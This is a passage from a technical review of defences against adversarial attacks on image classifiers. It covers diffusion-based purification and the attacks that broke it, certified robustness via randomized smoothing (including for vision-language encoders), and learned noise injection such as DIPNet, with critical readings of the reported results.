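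The missing gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. Its designers had reported 92.7% robust accuracy with WRN-28-10. But the input affects the result only through the steering term, which standard software leaves out of the gradient unless it is set to compute second derivatives, so their attack had no meaningful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included this term in the gradient and used 128 draws, majority-vote accuracy fell to 25.8%.

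They explain these failures with a theorem about what the attacker optimises. A gradient taken through the whole defence shapes every denoising step, because the denoiser is itself a neural network that small changes can mislead. The purifier is therefore not a fixed projection onto natural images that the attacker has to get around. The theorem does not establish how far an attacker can push the denoiser within a given budget, so we still depend on experiments to measure that.

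In one of those experiments, Kassis and colleagues nearly broke the defence entirely with broad, smooth perturbations. They made these by passing the image through a chain of filters whose weights they optimised separately for each pixel. They limited LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, to 0.05 instead of using an ℓ∞ budget. DiffPure kept only 2.7–3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight, it kept 0% for all three classifiers. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, accuracy was still only 0.8%.

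The attack has no pixel budget, so these figures don't replace the roughly 40% at 8/255, but they show that the purifier's randomness gives no general protection. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel and cancels out over an area, so a smooth change survives it, just as broad patterns survive a blur.

### Training the denoiser on attacks

If the denoiser removes little of the perturbation, developers can train it to remove more. Liu and colleagues proposed a loop that computes a perturbation that makes a fixed classifier fail on the denoised image, then trains the denoiser on images with that perturbation. Because diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, the researchers also remap the perturbation's values to resemble it. They report consistent improvements across several purifiers and datasets.

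Li and colleagues' ADBM, or adversarial diffusion bridge model, changes the path that the denoiser learns to follow. An ordinary diffusion model learns to get from a noisy clean image back to the clean image. ADBM learns to get from a noisy attacked image to the clean one. Its training input at step t is

√αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · n + cₜ · δ, with cₜ = α_T(1 − αₜ) / [√αₜ(1 − α_T)],

where δ is the perturbation and T is the step at which purification starts. At t = T, cₜ equals √α_T, so the input is exactly what the purifier would receive from an attacker. At t = 0, αₜ is 1 and cₜ is zero, so the perturbation has gone. The network learns to predict the noise plus a matching share of δ, and subtracts both.

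Li and colleagues find δ by taking three PGD steps against a frozen classifier. They draw t and n once per training step and hold them fixed while computing δ, which avoids the computation EOT would require. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

The result was compared with other defences on CIFAR-10, using the WRN-70-16 classifier. The purifiers were tested against PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws, and the adversarially trained network was tested against AutoAttack. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

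| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM gains 5.5 points over DiffPure on the type of attack it was trained on, and 5.3 and 2.5 points on the other two types. Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the improvement looks real but modest. Testing against an attacker who knows the random draws would help show whether the gain comes from better purification or from greater unpredictability.

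The strongest argument for purifiers comes from comparing them with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is far more robust than either purifier when the attacker stays within 8/255, but much less robust when the attacker can choose another kind of perturbation budget.

Purifiers do better still when the attacker has no gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers perturbations from the undefended classifier, all at 8/255. Average accuracy was 93.2% for ADBM, 92.2% for DiffPure and 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network. Query attacks compare outputs across queries, and the purifier's fresh noise disrupts that comparison, so an attacker who averages repeated queries may do better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests showed that transferring perturbations from another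 purifier is also a stronger test than transferring them from the undefended classifier.

Rebuilding images with diffusion models has become faster. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use because its running time grows with the number of denoising steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, ADBM with a single denoising step kept 45.7% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255, two percentage points less than with five steps.

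### Purifiers from 2026

New purifiers continue to appear with high robust accuracy, but that accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which purifies an image by minimising an expected reconstruction error, reaches 69.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a BPDA attack, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method in that test. The 69.1% is weak evidence of robustness, because DiffPure also kept more than 80% accuracy under BPDA, twice its accuracy under an attack that used the exact gradient.

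*NADD* (2026), a purifier that amplifies the noise, was tested much better. It uses only 38 diffusion steps, so the attack, PGD with EOT over 20 draws, could use full gradients. The attack ran for 200 iterations on CIFAR-10, as many as in Li and colleagues' evaluation, but for only 20 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results deserve less confidence.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, taking full gradients through the purifier. It uses AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training, though it cites evidence that PGD with EOT is more effective against diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's robust accuracy differed by almost 17 points between the two attacks. If the difference is similar here, AMRM-Pure's robust accuracy is well below what AutoAttack indicates.

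*TARO* (2026) is unusual in testing a new purifier against the smooth perturbations from DiffBreak. With EOT over 20 draws on CIFAR-10, both one-step denoising and a newer version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%, which confirms the result of Kassis and colleagues. TARO, which rebuilds the image by optimisation, remained substantially more robust. The test used 64 images and 100 attack steps, with results averaged over three trials. This is enough to distinguish TARO from a defence that fails completely, but not to measure its robustness precisely, because there were too few images.

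## Certifying a prediction by voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on a defence's robustness, whereas attacks can only lower the upper bound, as they did for DiffPure. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, has the model classify each copy and takes the most common answer. If the vote is clear enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation up to a certain length changes the winner. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of this theorem now in general use.

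### The theorem

Let f be the model and η Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is highest.

Suppose that f gives its top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

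Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 50%, about 1 at 84% and 2.33 at 99%. The certified radius R therefore grows with the noise level and the margin of the vote.

The proof looks for the worst possible model. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all models that give the top class probability p around x, Cohen and colleagues ask which one would lose the most votes from this move. The answer is a model with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that model, only the noise along δ matters, and this has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, so after the move the top class keeps a probability of

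Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The worst-case model's vote share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other model with the same p has at least as large a share. No larger radius can be certified from p alone, because for any longer δ some model with the same p would change its answer.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be random and may be a network of any size. It also doesn't imply that voting makes a model more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that voting doesn't change the answers of a two-class linear classifier, and that R is then the distance from the input to the classifier's boundary. Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example had the same outcome.

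The ratio ‖δ‖₂/σ also explains why DiffPure has no certificate at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an attack of that size can shift the image by about ten standard deviations of the noise. A certificate would require showing that the model errs on fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³, which would take more votes than anyone could collect.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

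1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify n fresh copies, normally 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound p that exceeds the true probability in at most a share α of cases, normally 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 must use fresh copies, because a class chosen because it leads in one sample tends to have a larger share of the votes in that sample than it has overall.

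Suppose all 1,000 copies get the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.993, so Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 2.46 and the radius R is about 2.46σ, or 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If ten votes had gone to other classes, p would be about 0.976 and R about 1.98σ.

Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius, and the limit rises slowly.

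| Unanimous votes | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares. It then calibrates the predicted radii on held-out data using conformal prediction. The resulting guarantee normally holds on average over inputs that resemble the held-out data, so it is weaker than a bound computed for each image.

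*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without randomness, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes far more samples. When the vote is unanimous, however, reducing the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes needed for the same radius. The paper also objects that each certificate takes thousands of model calls, which is harder to answer.

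A deployed system can vote without computing a radius. Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies. It abstains when the winner's lead could be due to chance, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can't change the true winner but may bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains most of the time.

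If a defender computes R for an image that someone may already have altered, the theorem implies that any original within R of that image would have got the same answer, although that answer may be wrong.

### Choosing σ

A small σ leaves the image easy to recognise but limits the radius. At σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.95. With this setting, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 67% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1.0, it classified 44% correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3.

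The model must recognise images under noise far larger than the perturbations the guarantee covers. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Clean photographs contain nothing like this noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on images with the same level of noise added.

The best σ differs from image to image, but a defender can't simply choose it separately for each input, because an attacker could alter the image to change the choice. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the theorem still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius. They use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ, certify that choice by voting as well, and report the smaller of the two radii. This adds about 60% to the computation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from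 0.5 to 1.0 was 16–20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary σ.

### What an ℓ2 radius covers in ℓ∞

A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by at most a has an ℓ2 length of at most a√d. A certified radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388, so

R = 1 guarantees 1/388 ≈ 0.66/255.

A radius of 1 doesn't cover even a change of 1/255 to every pixel value, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2, which requires σ = 3.2 even if all 100,000 votes agree. That noise is three times as large as the difference between black and white. For ordinary photographs, these certificates therefore guarantee almost nothing against the ℓ∞ budgets that most attack papers use. On CIFAR-10, where d is only 3,072, a radius of 1 covers changes of up to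 4.6/255 to every pixel value.

An ℓ2 radius means more when the change is concentrated. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a length of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. (Defences against large patches use a different kind of certificate.)

Tables that mix ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are easy to misread. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with certified accuracy at the same numerical ℓ2 radius, and warns that this comparison doesn't prove that the certificate covers the ℓ∞ attacks.

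### Removing the noise before each vote

An owner who can't retrain a classifier on noise can clean each noisy copy first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained a denoiser for this purpose and placed it in front of an existing classifier:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η)).

The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any f. On ImageNet, however, the method certified 33% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for the network trained on noise.

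Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing. They choose the diffusion step t at which the model expects the right amount of noise,

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ,

and multiply the noisy image by √αₜ to match the model's scale. On that scale, from −1 to 1, σ = 0.25 counts as 0.5, so αₜ is 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single pass instead of DiffPure's many small steps.

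The single pass saves computation and usually improves accuracy. It gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full random process adds sharp details that may belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra random steps lower clean accuracy on ImageNet. The fresh noise seems to cause the harm, because a deterministic process with 35 passes beat the single pass. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the deterministic process raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but a certificate would need 35 times as many calls to the denoiser.

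Carlini and colleagues also investigated why diffusion models do better than purpose-built denoisers. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of images denoised by a model trained on the full range of levels.

Their ImageNet classifier, BEiT, has 88.6% accuracy without noise. The table gives results for 1,000 photographs with 10,000 votes each.

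| σ | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ. Papers usually report the best figure in each column, here 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%. No single system achieves all five, because a defender must choose one σ.

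### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace much of the remaining loss of accuracy to the denoiser's mistakes. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate, so at high σ the classifier receives images unlike its training data. They adjust the random noise with a gradient step that increases the classifier's loss, denoise the image, and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

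*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one vision transformer to produce similar features for an image at neighbouring noise levels. It then fine-tunes the transformer to classify noisy copies directly, without a separate denoiser.

The table gives the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at each ℓ2 radius.

| Method | Images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
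|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (2019) | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no training (2022) | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Single transformer (2025) | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned on hard noise (2025) | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but with a sample of 100 images, the 74% at a radius of 0.5 has an interval of about ±9 points, which is too wide to distinguish this method from the 2022 one. The lead at 1.5 is too large to be chance, but much of it may come from fine-tuning itself, since a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary random noise reached 49% in the same test.

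Lei and colleagues report that their single transformer beats the diffusion denoiser at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. For that comparison, they paired the denoiser with a classifier that has 81% clean accuracy and is about as large as their own. With the larger classifier used in 2022, the denoiser still does better at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. The transformer has a clearer advantage in speed: a smaller version certifies a photograph with 10,000 votes in 6 seconds, while the diffusion pipeline takes almost four minutes on the same hardware.

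Two methods from 2026 report large gains on CIFAR-10. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents one of them and reports a certified accuracy of 78.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for the best diffusion version of 2022. On ImageNet, the paper describes its accuracy only as competitive, but the method runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines.

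*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 3, where the best earlier method in its table has 29.2%. Its method avoids most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near each input. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such approximation, so a jump of this size is a reason to check how large the approximation error can be.

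### Denoising for tasks other than classification

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (*Beyond Classification*, 2025) tested the denoising step on DINOv2 in four tasks. They denoised one noisy copy of each image and took no vote, so they measured performance under attack but did not certify any predictions. The two noise levels correspond to σ ≈ 0.02 and σ ≈ 1.0 under the usual noise schedule of their diffusion model. The table shows the effect on clean images for the smallest DINOv2.

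| Task | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Outlining objects (overlap) | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Finding landmarks (mean average precision) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Larger models were not more robust to noise. High noise increased the largest model's depth error by 57% and cut its landmark score from 88.9 to 66.5, though three-level dithering had barely reduced its performance on that task.

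Low noise defended poorly against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255. Classification accuracy was 2.2% under SIA computed without the denoiser, and zero under PGD computed through the denoiser.

In Belousov and colleagues' results, the strongest version of PGD against the high-noise defence was the one computed through high-noise denoising. It lowered accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 79.4% for unaware PGD. It used one random draw per step, so an attack with EOT would probably lower accuracy further. Belousov and colleagues write that attacks computed this way fail whatever the defence, but their results support this only for targets with no defence or a low-noise one.

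A vote could not have certified these images against the full budget. A perturbation of 3/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 4.6, and at σ = 1.0 even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.8. The study also omits the noise levels between its two extremes, such as σ = 0.25 and 0.5, where certified accuracy on ImageNet is highest.

### Certifying the features of a multimodal model

A multimodal model that writes a caption has no fixed list of classes to vote on. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts the model's answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifies the class. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the output of the image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers for the language model.

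They replace the encoder's output e(x), scaled to length one, with its average over noisy copies, ê(x). They compare outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Let

S = ½ (1 + average cosine between e(x + η) and e(x)).

If the perturbation δ has an ℓ2 length of at most r, and r/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(S), then

cosine between ê(x + δ) and e(x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.

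The score S replaces the vote share p. For example, if noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.8 with the clean image, S is 0.9. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 can't push that average below 0.57.

Xia and colleagues count an image as protected as long as the guaranteed cosine similarity exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of less than 60 degrees. Existing encoders are too sensitive to noise for this to work well, so the researchers add a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it. At σ = 0.5, these additions raised the average certified radius from 0.10 to 0.46 for the CLIP encoder and from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.51 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about a third of 1/255.

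The certificate guarantees that the features of the attacked image point in roughly the same direction as those of the clean one, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The bound doesn't cover the language model that turns the features into words, and features up to 60 degrees apart may lead to different words. The answer for the clean image may also have been wrong.

An answer can be certified when a simple rule produces it. If the system picks the class whose reference vector is closest to the features, one can calculate how far the features can turn before another class becomes the closest. With SigLIP 2, this method certified 81.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, about the same as an ordinary vote (80.9%). These figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet results above because the test used only 50 of the 1,000 classes. When the task was to find the right caption among many similar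 ones, certified accuracy at the same radius was at most 16%.

For complete multimodal models, Xia and colleagues report only tests under attack. With eight noisy copies per image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept at least 84.8% accuracy on ten ImageNet classes under three attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with at most 8.2% without the defence. A perturbation within that budget can have an ℓ2 length of 24 or more, about fifty times the average certified radius, so the certificate doesn't explain this result.

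Their other experiments give reason to doubt that it would survive a better attack. At an ℓ2 length of 8, ordinary PGD left 80% of SigLIP 2's images with a cosine above 0.5, while an AutoAttack-style version left 2.4%.

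## Training with learned noise at every layer

Randomized smoothing adds noise of a fixed strength to the input. Other methods add noise before each layer of the network and learn its strength during training. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) is an early example, with trainable noise levels that differ between layers. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version, DIPNet, and tests it on vision transformers, language models, ResNets and small networks for tabular data.

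DIPNet is a form of smoothing, so the word "projection" is misleading here. It replaces each layer's input v with a random draw from N(v, Σ), a normal distribution centred on v whose spread Σ the network learns. The draw can land anywhere, whereas PCA and Defense-GAN move an input to a nearby point in a restricted set. DIPNet also requires training the model, which most preprocessing defences avoid.

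### How training sets the noise

Σ is diagonal, so every entry of v gets its own independent noise with some variance s. If training minimised only the prediction loss, it would shrink these variances to zero, because noise usually makes predictions worse. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, describe this problem in an earlier method that also learns noise for each layer, and they add a term that rewards larger noise. DIPNet's loss has two extra terms:

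loss = prediction loss averaged over the noise + Σⱼ (α sⱼ − β ln sⱼ) + κ × variance of the output.

The sum runs over all the noise variances in all the layers. The logarithm makes the penalty very large when a variance is near zero, and the α term makes it very large when a variance is large. Minimising this penalty alone would set every variance to β/α. Hao and colleagues derive the penalty by treating the noise as an unobserved quantity that has a normal distribution with variance γ before training, in which case β/α equals γ. The developer therefore sets a preferred noise level by choosing α and β.

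The last term, with weight κ, penalises a network whose answer to the same input changes from one draw to the next. Training then works as follows:

1. Run each training example through the network m times, with fresh noise at every layer.
2. Average the m prediction losses.
3. Estimate the variance of the output from the squared differences between runs. If two runs give 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.
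4. Add the penalty on the noise variances, and update the weights and variances together by gradient descent.

To make a prediction, DIPNet runs the input through the network k times and averages the outputs. Averaging divides the random variance of the output by k but takes k times as much computation. In the vision-transformer tests, Hao and colleagues used k = 1, so those results come from a single random pass.

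Three vision transformers learned noise coefficients of 1.4121, −1.4141 and 1.4141. The sign makes no difference because the noise is symmetric. All three magnitudes are within 0.2% of √2, although the largest network has about sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest. The most likely explanation is that the penalty, which is lowest at a variance of 2, set the noise level and the images had very little influence on it.

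### What the Lipschitz theorem proves

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input. Hao and colleagues prove that noise can reduce this constant for a single layer. Let b be the greatest length that the gradient of one of the layer's outputs reaches anywhere. Call a point steep if the gradient there is longer than cb, for some c between 0 and 1. If the steep points together fill a volume of less than C, then for any ε > 0 there is a noise distribution for which

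length of the averaged gradient < (c + ε) b everywhere.

(Here ε is just a small positive number, not a perturbation budget.)

To prove it, draw the noise uniformly from a region of volume ζC. Wherever the input lies, the noisy input is then spread evenly over a region of that volume, and steep points fill less than C of it. The chance of hitting one is below 1/ζ. The gradient is at most b at a steep point and at most cb elsewhere, so the average is at most

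b/ζ + cb,

and any ζ above 1/ε is large enough. With c = 0.2 and noise spread over 20 times the volume of the steep points, for example, the averaged gradient is at most a quarter of the old maximum. The same argument works for second derivatives, which measure how sharply the function bends.

The theorem does not cover accuracy. For example, suppose a layer with one input and one output rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 0.1 and is flat everywhere else. Its steepest slope is 10, and averaging over uniform noise of total width 1 lowers this to 1. Two inputs that lie 0.1 to either side of the middle, which used to give 0 and 1, now give 0.4 and 0.6. If the classifier splits at 0.5, an attacker still has to move either input by 0.1 to change its class. The Lipschitz constant has fallen by 90%, but the classifier is no more robust because the gap between the outputs has shrunk too.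 A single noisy pass also now misclassifies each of these inputs 40% of the time.

Many common layers don't meet the theorem's condition either. A linear layer has the same gradient everywhere. A ReLU layer, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, is steep on half of its input space. In both cases the steep points fill an infinite volume, and no amount of noise lowers the maximum of the averaged gradient.

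The noise in the proof also differs from the noise in DIPNet. The proof uses a uniform distribution that is as wide as necessary, whereas DIPNet uses Gaussian noise whose width is learned through the loss. A wide enough Gaussian would also work for the proof, but training includes no check that the learned Gaussian is wide enough, or that the network could still classify inputs with that much noise.

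### Clean accuracy after training on perturbed images

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In two of the three conditions, they perturbed the training images, using Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2) in one and the FGSM attack (ε = 0.2) in the other. They measured the finished networks' accuracy only on clean test images, but they present the results as robustness under adversarial attack.

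| Added to training images | Method | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard | 84.71% | 89.59% | 92.46% |
| Nothing | Input noise | 65.45% | 84.84% | 88.32% |
| Nothing | DIPNet | 85.36% | 90.06% | 92.84% |
| Gaussian noise | Standard | 46.31% | 75.65% | 69.13% |
| Gaussian noise | Input noise | 47.04% | 74.31% | 68.74% |
| Gaussian noise | DIPNet | 51.62% | 78.21% | 69.31% |
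| FGSM | Standard | 20.89% | 65.64% | 70.75% |
| FGSM | Input noise | 23.22% | 65.55% | 77.30% |
| FGSM | DIPNet | 27.19% | 69.17% | 74.17% |

The last three rows show the clean accuracy that remains after adversarial training with FGSM. For ViT-Tiny, DIPNet raises it from 20.89% to 27.19%. This gain is far too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images, though the network still misclassifies almost three quarters of them. For ViT-Base, ordinary input noise gives higher accuracy than DIPNet (77.30% against 74.17%).

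Higher clean accuracy in this test could even accompany lower robustness. If noise blurs the FGSM perturbation during training, the network learns from easier examples, so training does less to make it robust. Hao and colleagues themselves suggest that input noise partly weakened the attack on ViT-Base. DIPNet's noise might do the same, but we can't determine this from accuracy on clean images.

The input-noise baseline is also weaker than it should be. Hao and colleagues call it randomized smoothing, but they classified only one noisy copy of each image instead of taking a vote over many. With unperturbed training images, the baseline lowered ViT-Tiny's accuracy by 19 points at σ = 0.01. That is surprisingly large for such weak noise, given how accurate Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 remained at σ = 0.25. Something may have been wrong with the baseline's training.

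Further tests with Gaussian noise on the training images varied the noise inside DIPNet:

| Noise inside the network | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.31% | 75.65% | 69.13% |
| Learned, first two layers | 51.90% | 75.99% | 71.78% |
| Learned, every layer | 51.62% | 78.21% | 69.31% |
| Fixed at 0.5, every layer | 51.91% | 77.02% | 69.95% |
| Fixed at the learned value, every layer | 45.24% | 72.29% | 64.82% |

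A fixed coefficient of 0.5 did slightly better than a learned one on two of the three networks, and so did noise at only two layers. When Hao and colleagues used the final learned value from the start of training, all three networks did worse than with no noise. The learned coefficient starts small and grows, so the networks may benefit from starting with weak noise. If that is the reason, a developer could get the same effect by raising the noise on a schedule instead of learning it.

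DIPNet gained between 0.04 and 0.96 points in five comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ResNets trained and tested on clean images. Each gain is small enough to be chance if we treat the two results in each comparison as independent samples, although DIPNet did better in all five.

### Word problems and weather data

The language-model test involved no attack either. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three small models for one pass over the training data, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level arithmetic word problems.

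| Model | Standard fine-tuning | DIPNet | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.68% | 35.56% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.45% | 75.66% | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.00% | 42.08% | 1 |

Each Llama score has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points, nearly as large as the 2.9-point gain. But both versions answered the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than these separate intervals imply. If there were fewer than about 375 questions on which one version was right and the other wrong, a lead of 38 questions is unlikely to be sampling error. However, all the results come from one random seed, and a second training run could easily move a score by a point or two. The evidence for a gain is weak for Qwen, and Gemma shows no gain.

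To test distribution shift, Hao and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to forecast air temperature from weather measurements. They used three network sizes and three amounts of training data, and tested each network on familiar conditions and on conditions absent from training. DIPNet reduced the error in all nine comparisons, by 1–6% on familiar data and by 5–38% on shifted data. The largest reduction was from 0.0898 to 0.0558.

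However, the results on shifted data look noisy. In all three sizes, the standard network did worse with two thirds of the training data than with one third, which is hard to explain except by chance. The only baseline was standard training, so we don't know whether plain input noise or a penalty on large weights would have helped as much. Hao and colleagues show that, for a one-layer linear model, their stability term is exactly a penalty on large weights.

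They also report "adversarial" errors for small networks on four other tabular datasets. DIPNet's error was lower in 34 of 36 comparisons, but they don't name the attack or its budget, so the numbers are hard to use.

On images, DIPNet has yet to outperform a simpler method. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, add noise to the training images for one full epoch about every five epochs. For a ViT-B/16, Gaussian noise on this schedule lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 69.5 to 66.1 and the error on clean images from 20.1% to 19.5%, averaged over five seeds. At prediction, the method adds no noise and needs no extra passes.

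### Noise shaped by the attack

DIPNet's Σ is diagonal, so the noise in one entry is uncorrelated with the noise in any other. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that this sacrifices a good deal of robustness. The idea of using correlated noise came from neuroscience, where the responses of cortical neurons to a repeated stimulus vary in correlated ways. Preble and colleagues reasoned that noise should be largest in the directions in which an attack moves a layer's activations, so that later layers learn to ignore those directions.

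Their method has four steps:

1. Run clean and modified versions of the training images through a trained network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the differences.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, scaled to a chosen total strength.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the rest on clean images.

The noise stays on when the network is in use. Preble and colleagues attack the finished network, which Hao and colleagues did not do. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothes. The attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16. "Diagonal" noise varies in strength between neurons but has no correlations, and "uniform" noise is equally strong everywhere. All three kinds of noise in a row have the same average variance.

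| Test | Full covariance | Diagonal | Uniform | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's PGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Ordinary PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
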